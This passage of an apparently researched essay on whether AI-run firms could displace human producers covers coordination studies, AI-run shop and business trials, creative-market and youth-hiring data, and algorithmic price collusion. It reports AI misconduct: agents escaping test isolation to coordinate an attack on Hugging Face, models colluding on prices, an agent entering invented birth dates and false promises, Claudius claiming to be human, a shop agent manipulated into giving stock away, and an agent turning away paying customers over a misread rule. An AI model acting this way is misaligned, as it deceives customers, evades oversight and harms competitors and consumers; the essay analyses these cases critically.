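Some of those assumptions favour AI. One is that firms can rent any number of copies at a constant price, although in practice a rush to run more of them could make compute expensive. Others are that new firms can enter freely, that customers have no preference for human work, and that people never learn new skills.

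The model also favours people by assuming there is only one kind of AI, so AI-only teams can't combine different strengths. If one AI had a skill of 7 at one task and 1 at another, and a second AI had the reverse, each would have a competence of 1.75 alone, but as a team they would have a competence of 4. Human teams would keep their mosaic advantage only if AI developers couldn't produce that kind of variety, but developers already sell models with different strengths.

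### Larger firms or smaller ones

Coase's argument can also predict that AI will make firms smaller. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might very cheaply find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. If markets cost less to use, firms have less reason to do everything themselves.

*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI services for accounting, law or healthcare. Suppose a complete bookkeeping service costs $1,200 a year, while its parts cost $900 from separate sellers. A customer would buy the complete service if making the parts work together costs $500, but would buy the parts if an agent can do it for $50. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that services will split up unevenly, because oversight rules and the difficulty of moving complicated records would hold some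 of them together.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to make firms larger. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners could never collect all the knowledge that people on the spot have. A cafe manager who knows her neighbourhood's tastes should therefore control the cafe, because head office can't use that knowledge without her. But if AI can learn the same things from sales records, head office no longer needs to leave the decisions to her.

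In their model, once a manager's knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Here α is the share of the value of her extra effort that she could realise without head office, and λ is the factor by which the value of that effort rises when head office runs the cafes together. If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, the threshold for λ is 1.6, which means joint control must make her effort more than 60% more valuable to meet this condition. Before her knowledge can be transferred, it is better in the model for her to own the cafe.

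Hadfield and Koh also see forces that would make firms larger. An AI-run firm's work produces data that can improve its systems, and every copy can use the improvement at once. If skills learned in one industry also transfer to others, a few large firms operating in almost every industry could suddenly replace many specialised ones.

AI could lower the costs of both using markets and managing work within firms, so the size of firms depends on which cost falls faster. Imas and colleagues cite an early finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar companies, which fits their prediction for AI that is skilled but coordinates poorly. This evidence is hard to interpret because headcount alone would make a company with five employees and 10,000 AI copies look small. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring spending on compute as well as payroll.

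Human producers could lose to many small AI-run firms as easily as to a single large one. Firm size matters more for who would set prices afterwards.

### How well AI agents coordinate now

The case for giant AI firms assumes that AI copies will eventually coordinate far better than they do today. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using the same tools and total compute. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Using a team also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

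Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked the results, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly reports that a structured team limits the extra work that each new agent creates.

Imas and colleagues cite the planning result and the 17.2-fold figure as evidence that AI coordinates poorly, but leave out the gain on financial analysis. The tests also don't measure coordination as Imas and colleagues' model defines it. Kim and colleagues held total compute fixed, so each agent in a larger team had less of it, whereas in the model every new copy brings its own compute.

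The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which Imas and colleagues also cite, are closer to the quantity the model uses. Ord puts AI coordination between 0.48 and 0.68, which means that doubling a large team raises its output by about 39% to 60%. Both figures are well below 1, though they leave out the value of finishing sooner. They are also below the example's 0.75 for human specialists, but that number is assumed, so the comparison doesn't show that people coordinate better than AIs.

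In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test was graded instead of doing their assigned tasks. But several hundred agents did act together without a manager. An owner would have reason to worry about both what such agents coordinate to do and how well they coordinate.

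It is also unclear whether better models would remove the problem. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds that the failures in 1,642 runs by AI teams fit almost perfectly into the categories of problem that researchers have long found in human organisations. The paper argues that any group with a shared goal has to solve these problems, whether its members are people or machines. If so, identical weights and perfect handovers would help with some of them, but an AI team would still have to divide up the work and decide between conflicting plans.

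Poor coordination among AI systems protects people only in work that requires coordination. One client's accounts rarely depend on another's, so an AI-run bookkeeping firm with 400 clients could assign each one to a separate copy of an AI system, with no communication between copies. If each copy can keep one set of books reliably for less than a person would charge, the firm could take clients from human bookkeepers.

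## How businesses run by AI have performed

Running a bookkeeping firm means finding clients, setting prices and noticing when money is running short, as well as keeping accurate books. Several companies have put AI systems in charge of all these jobs at once, first in simulations and then with real money.

### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, the startup behind the AI-supervised cafe, began in late 2024 with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year. Every model failed at first. The best one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime and declared its business metaphysically impossible, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten Andon's human baseline.

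Andon then made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this second version, in which the agent also has to deal with suppliers who work against it. Each model's score is an average over five runs. Andon calculated that a good strategy would make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000.

In a competitive version, several AI models run rival vending machines on the same busy street. Claude Opus 5 did best in the latest test, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance can't be compared directly with the $62,000, because the rivals share customers and, as the article's title suggests, tried to fix prices. Newer models don't always do better. The news tracker Distill Intelligence lists a test in which Claude Fable 5 underperformed.

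People are much further ahead in Mini Amusement Parks, a theme park simulator from the startup Skyfall AI. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) first found that people did 6.5 times better than AI agents on the easy setting and 9.8 times better on the medium one. In a July 2026 revision, people did 11.4 and 15.3 times better. The revision specifies that the human players were experts, so the wider gaps may reflect better players rather than worse AI. Both versions predate the models of autumn 2026.

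The AI agents planned poorly over long periods, struggled with layout and uncertainty, and needed many attempts to learn what a person learns in a few. Running a vending machine depends less on these abilities, since last week's sales predict next week's well. Skyfall has a commercial interest in the result, because it is developing a system that it says goes beyond the limits of ordinary language models.

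### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In 2025, Anthropic let Claudius, a modified version of its Claude model, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, including for Dutch specialities that employees requested. But it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but saw clear ways to fix most of the problems.

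Andon Labs, which set up the shop with Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion about its agents in general. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that they used tools well and could handle small tasks, but planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One agent offered customers credits at its happy-hour discount. If a customer pays $8 for $10 of credit and spends it a week later, the shop has in effect borrowed $8 for a week at 25% interest.

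None of Andon's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, "despite regular intervention" from its staff. Such help can make an AI-run business look more profitable than it is. Suppose a shop reports a profit of $500 a month, but people spend 20 hours a month fixing the agent's mistakes. At $40 an hour, their time is worth $800, so the shop is losing $300 a month before compute costs.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, extra tools and more sites. By late 2025, the best models were running the vending business at a profit, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. Results had improved within a year, but the setting was easy because the shop was in its customers' own lunchroom. It didn't have to attract anyone and presumably paid no rent.

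Less friendly customers were a bigger problem. Another vending machine Andon helped set up went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the AI into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were trying to break it, but some customers would try too if they knew an AI ran their local shop.

### A shop and a cafe that pay rent

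*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon went from that machine to AI-run shops and cafes within about a year. In San Francisco, Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude and manages two human employees. The shop, Andon Market, sells snacks, candles and books (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026).

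By September 2026, the shop was losing money fast and had no customers when the local news site SFGate visited, according to Slashdot's summary. The Stockholm cafe, which an agent called Mona manages, has made sales of 44,000 kronor, or very roughly $5,000, according to Distill Intelligence, which adds that Mona accepted a loss on one event for the publicity. *Andon Labs lance Pion* attributes the early losses at both places to rent and wages, and reports that newer models have improved results somewhat.

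It is hard to know how much of this to blame on the AI. If half of Andon Market's revenue goes to buying stock, it has to sell $15,000 of goods a month, or about $500 a day, just to cover the rent. The starting budget would have paid the rent for 13 months, with nothing left for wages or stock. Many human managers would also fail with that lease. Andon's founders say they opened the shop to find out what Luna can't do, not to make retail profits.

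### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In September 2026, Andon let outsiders apply to use Pion, the system behind these businesses. Pion gives AI agents email, a phone, banking, a web browser and secure computers. Andon acknowledges that uncontrolled autonomous companies are risky and says automated monitoring is its top priority.

Andon then used Pion for a trial called Make Me a Million-Bench. Three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece, and nobody was allowed to help them. The agents had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and make refunds easy. They could not send unsolicited sales messages. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

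All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first on three-day profit by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on adverts, refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of the firms it ran, and asked for human help 21 times. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Doing little can help a business rank well on profit over three days, but it must make sales to take customers from its competitors.

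Fable was the only model that sold steadily on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Its customers bought energy-code reports for builders, funeral programmes and a few other things, but these sales did little to help the businesses. The funeral business brought in $338 from two sales and still lost $503, the largest loss of the 15 businesses.

Fable's main problem was turning visitors into buyers. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for a business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. Revenue would have been about $1,640, against spending of about $1,710, so the five businesses together would have nearly broken even. That leaves out the cost of serving the extra customers and the compute, which Andon did not publish. The 4% figure is also general, and these websites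 were unknown a week earlier.

The trial lasted only 77 hours, and most new businesses run by people would also lose money in that time. Andon did not test this by giving a group of people $1,000 each. It concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The results fit well with the claim that models can't yet do this, but it is harder to show from 12 sales that they are getting close.

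The models also broke rules to different degrees. Neon asked for less human help than the others, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. An owner who judged the models only by how much they could do alone would have preferred Neon.

### Businesses that already had customers

Skyfall avoided having to find a first customer by buying businesses that already had customers. It originally planned to spend up to $1 million on one small software company and double its revenue, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*. By November 2026, its system, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one and was still 3% below its level at purchase at another. The third was too new to judge, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in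 *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*.

The first result is the best from any of these trials, but Skyfall has left out much of what an investor would want to know. A 127.7% rise could take a business's monthly revenue from $1,000 to $2,277, or from $100,000 to $227,700. The rise is also in revenue, not profit, so if Steve spent an extra $2,000 a month on advertising to gain $1,277 in sales, the business would be worse off.

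Some of the growth may also have happened before Steve took over, because Skyfall AI gives the growth "over the last quarter" but says it has run its first two businesses on Steve for "over two months". Skyfall planned public dashboards that would show each business under an anonymous name, making it hard for outsiders to check the figures with customers.

Skyfall describes the second business more favourably than Stanciuc does, saying that revenue has stabilised after five years of decline and that new customers are arriving. Both accounts can be true. Stopping a five-year decline would be an achievement, but two months is too short a period to show whether the decline has ended or only paused.

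People still have a role in these businesses. Stanciuc writes that the owner approves the decisions that matter most. Before Steve acts, a set of rules sorts the action by type, cost and effect on customers. Depending on the result, Steve goes ahead, goes ahead and tells the owner, waits for approval, or doesn't act. For example, an owner might let Steve give refunds of up to $30 and approve larger ones personally.

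Steve is running the business if those decisions come up once a month, but is closer to a very capable assistant if they come up every day and include prices and advertising budgets. The same doubt applies to HurumoAI, because even a good result would not have shown how much of it was due to Evan Ratliff, its human chief executive.

During a website update at Skyfall, an AI growth agent and an AI engineering agent kept handing the same job back to each other, and one of them didn't have the access needed to do it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Human companies have this coordination problem too, and often fix it more slowly. But this is a single incident, reported by the company that sells the system.

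Skyfall plans to spend another $2 million on five more startups. Results from eight businesses would be more informative than results from three, if Skyfall reports on all of them. Someone who buys eight small companies and reports only the best one can show impressive growth without managing any of them well.

### Whole projects instead of whole firms

A firm also has to deliver work that clients will pay for, and there is more careful evidence on this than on management. The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields including architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good.

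When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 16.1%, from Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reports that this came about eight months later, and that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The testers ran Fable 5 on 218 of the projects, so it succeeded on about 35. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, which probably accounts for some of the gain. These scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

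An AI-run firm whose work fell short on five projects out of six would soon run out of clients. It could avoid this by accepting only the projects it does well, but it would need to know in advance which those were, or at least spot its failures before the client did. AI isn't currently good at this. According to The Decoder, AI judges rated the AI agents' work too generously, so a firm that relied on them would send out bad work without knowing it.

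Newer models have come closer to human standards on office work but have not reached them. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

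A model that scores 65% couldn't necessarily replace two-thirds of the staff, because a set of accounts that is correct apart from the tax calculation may be worthless to the client until a bookkeeper fixes it. If fixing it takes a third as long as doing the accounts from scratch, a firm that combines AI with bookkeepers could still undercut one that doesn't use AI. It could also beat an AI-run firm that sends out the accounts uncorrected.

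### What a fair test would look like

Most of these trials test whether an AI system can run a business at all. To outcompete human producers, it has to run one better or more cheaply than they do, but almost no trial with a real business has compared AI with a human manager in the same position.

The companies that report the results also have something to gain from them. Anthropic sells the models, Andon offers Pion and Skyfall is promoting Steve. But Anthropic and Andon have been open about failures, and stories about failures such as the tungsten cubes spread more easily than stories about routine restocking. Readers may therefore think too little of AI managers after some trials and too much of them after others.

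To run a fair test, researchers could start with a large group of similar small businesses that already have customers, such as bookkeeping firms with about 400 clients each. They would randomly assign each firm to a human manager without AI tools, a human manager with them, or an AI system. The second group matters because a human-run firm that is losing clients to an AI-run rival can start using AI itself. If AI-run firms beat only the managers without AI tools, people could keep their firms by buying those tools.

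Each group would need many more firms than any trial has had so far. Suppose annual profits at similar firms have a standard deviation of $30,000, and AI management would raise the average by $15,000. The usual formula for the number of firms in each group is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30,000 / 15,000)²

This means a study would need about 63 firms per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five firms per group, the number each model ran in Andon's trial, a study would have the same chance of detecting an effect only if AI management changed average profits by more than $50,000.

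The test should last at least a year, and preferably two, so that it includes a tax season, a few employees leaving and some clients who don't pay. The accounts should include compute and every hour of human help, priced at what it would cost to hire someone. The researchers should announce in advance how they will measure success and publish the results for every firm, including those that close. They should also record broken promises and false statements, since a manager like Neon might raise profits for a year but leave the owner facing legal action afterwards.

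Researchers would need to measure the quality of the work as well as profits, because an owner can raise profits for a while by charging loyal clients more. The reviewers would need to judge the work without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. Customers are not always good judges of quality. In April 2026, Anthropic let Claude buy and sell real goods on behalf of 69 employees, who made 186 deals. It ran four versions of the market, and some models clearly got better results than others, but the employees with weaker models couldn't tell that they were getting worse results, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*.

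The results also depend on where the firms are. Comparing AI-run and human-run firms in separate towns shows which are better managed, but not which would win if they competed for the same clients. When they share a town, every client who moves to an AI-run firm counts twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other, which exaggerates the difference in how well the firms are managed. A good study would therefore use both setups, and follow the shared towns until it was clear whether the clients who had left were coming back.

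## What happened to human producers when AI entered their markets

Nobody has run such a test, but buyers have been choosing between AI-made and human-made pictures and books since late 2022. These markets provide some evidence on whether customers leave human producers when AI-made goods appear next to theirs, and on how the producers respond. They are poor evidence on whether AI can manage a firm, because most sellers of the AI-made goods are people who use AI as a tool.

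### Stock images

Stock image sites sell ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022, one of the largest began to let artists sell AI-made images if they labelled them, but it banned AI-made images of real brands because of copyright worries. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this restriction to compare more than 1,400 search terms that allowed AI images, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names. For example, if sales rose by 87% in the first group and 5% in the second, this method would attribute roughly the difference to AI.

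Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates:

| Change due to AI | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

On these figures, AI images make up about 64% of new images and 60% of sales. Buyers bought AI images even though they could see the labels and filter those images out.

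The number of artists working without AI fell about as much as their total sales, so those who stayed sold roughly as many images each as before. Their pay per image didn't change, because the site charges the same price for every picture and gives the artist a third. Most of the loss therefore fell on the artists who stopped, although some of them may only have switched to using AI. Goldberg infers from the 2% rise in quality that the weaker artists were the ones who left. But the 2025 version of the paper measured quality with a program that predicted sales from images sold before the change, so a picture could score well just by resembling older bestsellers.

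The estimates from the comparison with brands would also be off if photographers who gave up on tennis balls started photographing Teslas, because AI would then have increased the supply of brand images too. The charts in the 2025 version run only to about the start of 2024, when image generators were much worse than they are now.

AI took over the smallest markets almost completely. It took less of the market for pictures of people. Goldberg and Lam suggest this is because the site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, which may be difficult to get for a computer-generated face.

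### Illustrations and commissioned art

Artists who can't beat AI at one kind of picture may move to another. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. Among artists who did not adopt AI as their main tool, illustrators posted significantly less after the launch. Comic artists were less affected because a comic has to keep the same style from panel to panel.

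Illustrators also lost bookmarks, which matter to artists who turn attention into income. Those who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, reduced their output the most. Illustrators more exposed to AI competition avoided the tags used for AI images and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. On the stock image site, too, artists working without AI moved into niches. This works only until AI images enter those niches as well, and image generators have since become better at keeping a character consistent.

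An early study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang et al., 2023), found more encouraging results on a Chinese platform where customers commission art. Average prices fell after generative AI arrived, but orders rose enough to increase total revenue, and artists who were already on the platform gained the most. Much of the new demand came from individuals with simple needs.

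The Chinese artists may have done better because they sold a service and could use AI to provide it faster, whereas a stock photographer has to compete with finished pictures. Timing may also matter, since workers tend to gain while a machine can't do the job without them and lose once it can.

Early evidence from freelance writing and coding looked worse for human workers. Goldberg and Lam cite several studies that compared the periods before and after AI tools spread. The largest effects were on writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate. These comparisons can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring.

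### Books

The number of new ebooks Amazon received each month rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines a sample of 333,000 ebooks released since 2020 and every release in eight subcategories since 2008. It measures quality by the number of people who had rated each book, adjusted for the book's age.

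AI was allowed in every category of books, so the book study compared categories where releases grew quickly with categories where they grew slowly. This comparison is weaker than the one in the stock image study, because releases in a category could also grow quickly for reasons other than AI, such as a rise in demand for books about dragons.

The average new book now attracts fewer readers, but the 100 most popular releases in each category each month are about as popular as before, and the next thousand are more popular. This can happen if the number of releases grows fast enough. Suppose a category used to get 1,000 new books a month, and 10% of them found a decent readership. If it now gets 3,000 and only 6% find one, the average book is worse, but readers have 180 decent books to choose from instead of 100.

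In a later version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel used AI detection and found AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. These books were less popular, mostly because the writers who used AI tended to be ones whose books would have done worse anyway. AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. The January 2026 version had estimated a long-run gain of a quarter to a half.

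There is no clear sign that established authors have left the market. Those who published before the AI boom now publish faster, and their books still tend to be among the more popular. Newcomers write most of the unpopular ones. Some established authors use AI themselves. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, nearly all of whom had started publishing by 2023, 45% used it in their work.

Ratings don't measure what authors earn. If readers spent the same amount on three times as many books, the average book would earn a third as much, though most of that fall could come from books that hardly anyone reads. The increase in new books is mostly confined to Amazon. The number of new books with an ISBN, the standard code publishers use, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

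AI accounts for more than half of new items in both markets, but it has not done equally well in them. It also took more than half of the sales on the stock image site, while many of the new books have few readers.

### Whether buyers care who made it

Stock image buyers mostly want a new picture that suits an article or advert, and the AI label didn't put them off. Book readers may care more. Users of the review site Goodreads keep lists of books they believe AI wrote, and the creator of one list claims that sellers hide AI authorship because nobody would buy the books otherwise. That person isn't a typical reader, but if many readers feel the same way, some AI books are selling only because buyers can't tell that AI wrote them. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of who made it becomes economically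 important.

A preference for human work could also disappear when an AI agent does the shopping. If a baker tells her agent to find the cheapest reliable bookkeeper, her instruction gives no weight to whether the bookkeeper is human. The agent might also have a bias of its own, and she might never notice, just as Anthropic's employees didn't notice when weaker models got them worse deals.

### Young workers in the United States

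Most people don't sell their work on a platform, so to look for wider effects, economists rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do or help with. Bookkeepers rank high and nurses rank low.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

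The 19% is the gap between two groups; youth employment fell by only about 2% over the period. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap because one group gains a worker whom the other would have had. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

The best evidence that AI is responsible is that young workers lost ground in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, but not where they mainly use it as an aid. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are left out.

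Other results suggest that AI had a smaller effect, or none. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves that figure. The adjustment may not be right, because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in college. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have lost since mid-2020 only reversed that boom.

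ADP's data may exaggerate the effect too, because the sample leans towards large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a national survey. But the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where many of the exposed office jobs are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives AI a smaller role, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. It attributes 2.9 percentage points of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025 to a shortage of job openings, and another 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills.

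### France and Canada

In October 2026, the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a study of more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, the number of 21- to 29-year-olds hired on permanent contracts fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The most exposed include translators, journalists and bank staff. Permanent hires of young software developers fell by 42%.

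Fewer young people left permanent jobs as well. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports a 23% fall in departures in the most exposed occupations. Suppose a group of employers used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. With these changes they would hire 72 and lose 77, so their young workforce would shrink by only five a year. Hiring can therefore fall sharply while total employment barely changes. About 600 of the 6,000 firms studied used AI intensively, and their total employment had not fallen significantly compared with the others. The researchers measured how intensively firms used AI only in early 2026, long after the gap in hiring had opened, so they could not establish that AI caused the gap.

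Statistics Canada came to a different conclusion in November 2026. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, even among young people, as Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports. The figures from the three countries look like this:

| | Measure | Ages | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
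| United States | Number employed | 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France | Permanent hires | 21–29 | −28% | −8% |
| Canada | Hiring rate | 15–29 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The Canadian result differs mainly because youth hiring fell further in the less exposed jobs than in those where AI could most easily replace people, so AI is an unlikely explanation for the overall decline. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points to American tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. These factors could also hide an effect of AI if they hurt shops and restaurants more than offices.

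The studies also measure different things. A hiring rate compares new hires with the number of people already employed, so it can stay at 3% while an occupation shrinks from 1,000 workers to 900 and hires fall from 30 to 27. The Canadian age group includes teenagers, few of whom would have become accountants or programmers that year. Statistics Canada used a household survey, while the American and French researchers used administrative records, which are better for detecting changes in small groups.

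Coding was the exception in Canada, where the hiring rate for coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But Mehdi notes that the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and that firms may have hired too many people then. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble getting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in those occupations leave or lose their jobs about as often as other workers. The Bank dates the start of this change to 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation for it.

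### How close this comes to dominance

AI-run firms do not have economic dominance in any of these markets. AI images probably account for most new sales on the stock image site, but people still decide what to make and upload. The site could extend its ban from brands to everything else and still have almost half a billion pictures and videos, along with most of the artists who work without AI. The small markets where nearly all new images are AI-made come closest to dominance, but a photographer could re-enter many of them in an afternoon.

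Bookkeeping takes longer to learn, so the hiring figures matter even though few of these employers are AI-run. In the invented country, the bookkeeping colleges closed after human bookkeepers had lost their clients. In France and the United States, the loss of training may come first. Firms run by people still have nearly all of the market but are hiring fewer beginners, so there could be fewer experienced people to call on if AI-run firms later took over.

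So far, customers may be getting little of the benefit they got in the bookkeeping example, where prices fell by 40%. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but did not expect their own prices to fall significantly.

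## Who would set prices and control supply

In the bookkeeping country, AI-run firms spend $600 per client and charge $1,200. Clients switch to them because human firms charge $2,000. Once the human firms have closed, the price could fall towards $600 or rise, depending on whether the AI-run firms undercut each other. If AI copies coordinated so well that one firm took over the industry, it could set a monopoly price. Where several firms remain, each can win clients by charging less, but their pricing software may learn not to undercut the others.

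### How two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two AI-run firms share 1,000 clients equally. Each client costs $50 a month to serve and pays $100, so each firm earns $25,000 a month. If one firm cuts its price to $90 and takes every client, it earns $40,000 that month. The rival then drops its price to $60, and the first firm matches it. For two months they split the clients again and earn $5,000 a month each, and then both return to $100. Compared with keeping its price at $100 throughout, the first firm gains $15,000 and then loses $40,000. If both firms expect this, neither cuts its price, and clients keep paying twice what the service costs to provide.

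Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, partly because tacit collusion seems very hard for people to achieve.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn it alone. They used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates one of them:

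New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the program's weight on new experience, and δ is its weight on profit in the next period relative to profit now. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

The last term lets a program learn that a price cut affects later profits. With these values, earning $25,000 every month forever is worth $500,000. Cutting the price to $90 brings in $40,000 now but leads to two months of low profits, so it is worth only about $478,000. If the program's initial estimate for the cut is also $500,000, one attempt lowers it to about $496,700, and further attempts bring it closer to $478,000. The program then leaves its price at $100. If the rival never retaliated, the cut would be worth $515,000, and the program would learn to undercut.

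Both programs started with random prices and experimented less over time. They usually settled on high prices and on answering any price cut with one of their own, though nobody had programmed them to retaliate. In the simulated market, a product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.9. Depending on the settings, the programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

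To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to charge less for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The program that cut its price first lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which could not retaliate, priced almost competitively. So the high prices came from the threat of retaliation, not from a failure to learn.

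More sellers weakened the effect without removing it. Profits were 85% of the way to the monopoly level with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The most serious objection is that the programs learned very slowly. At one typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods, or eight years if prices changed every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a rival it had not trained against. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs that had not trained together, the 85% fell to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

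### Language models learn faster

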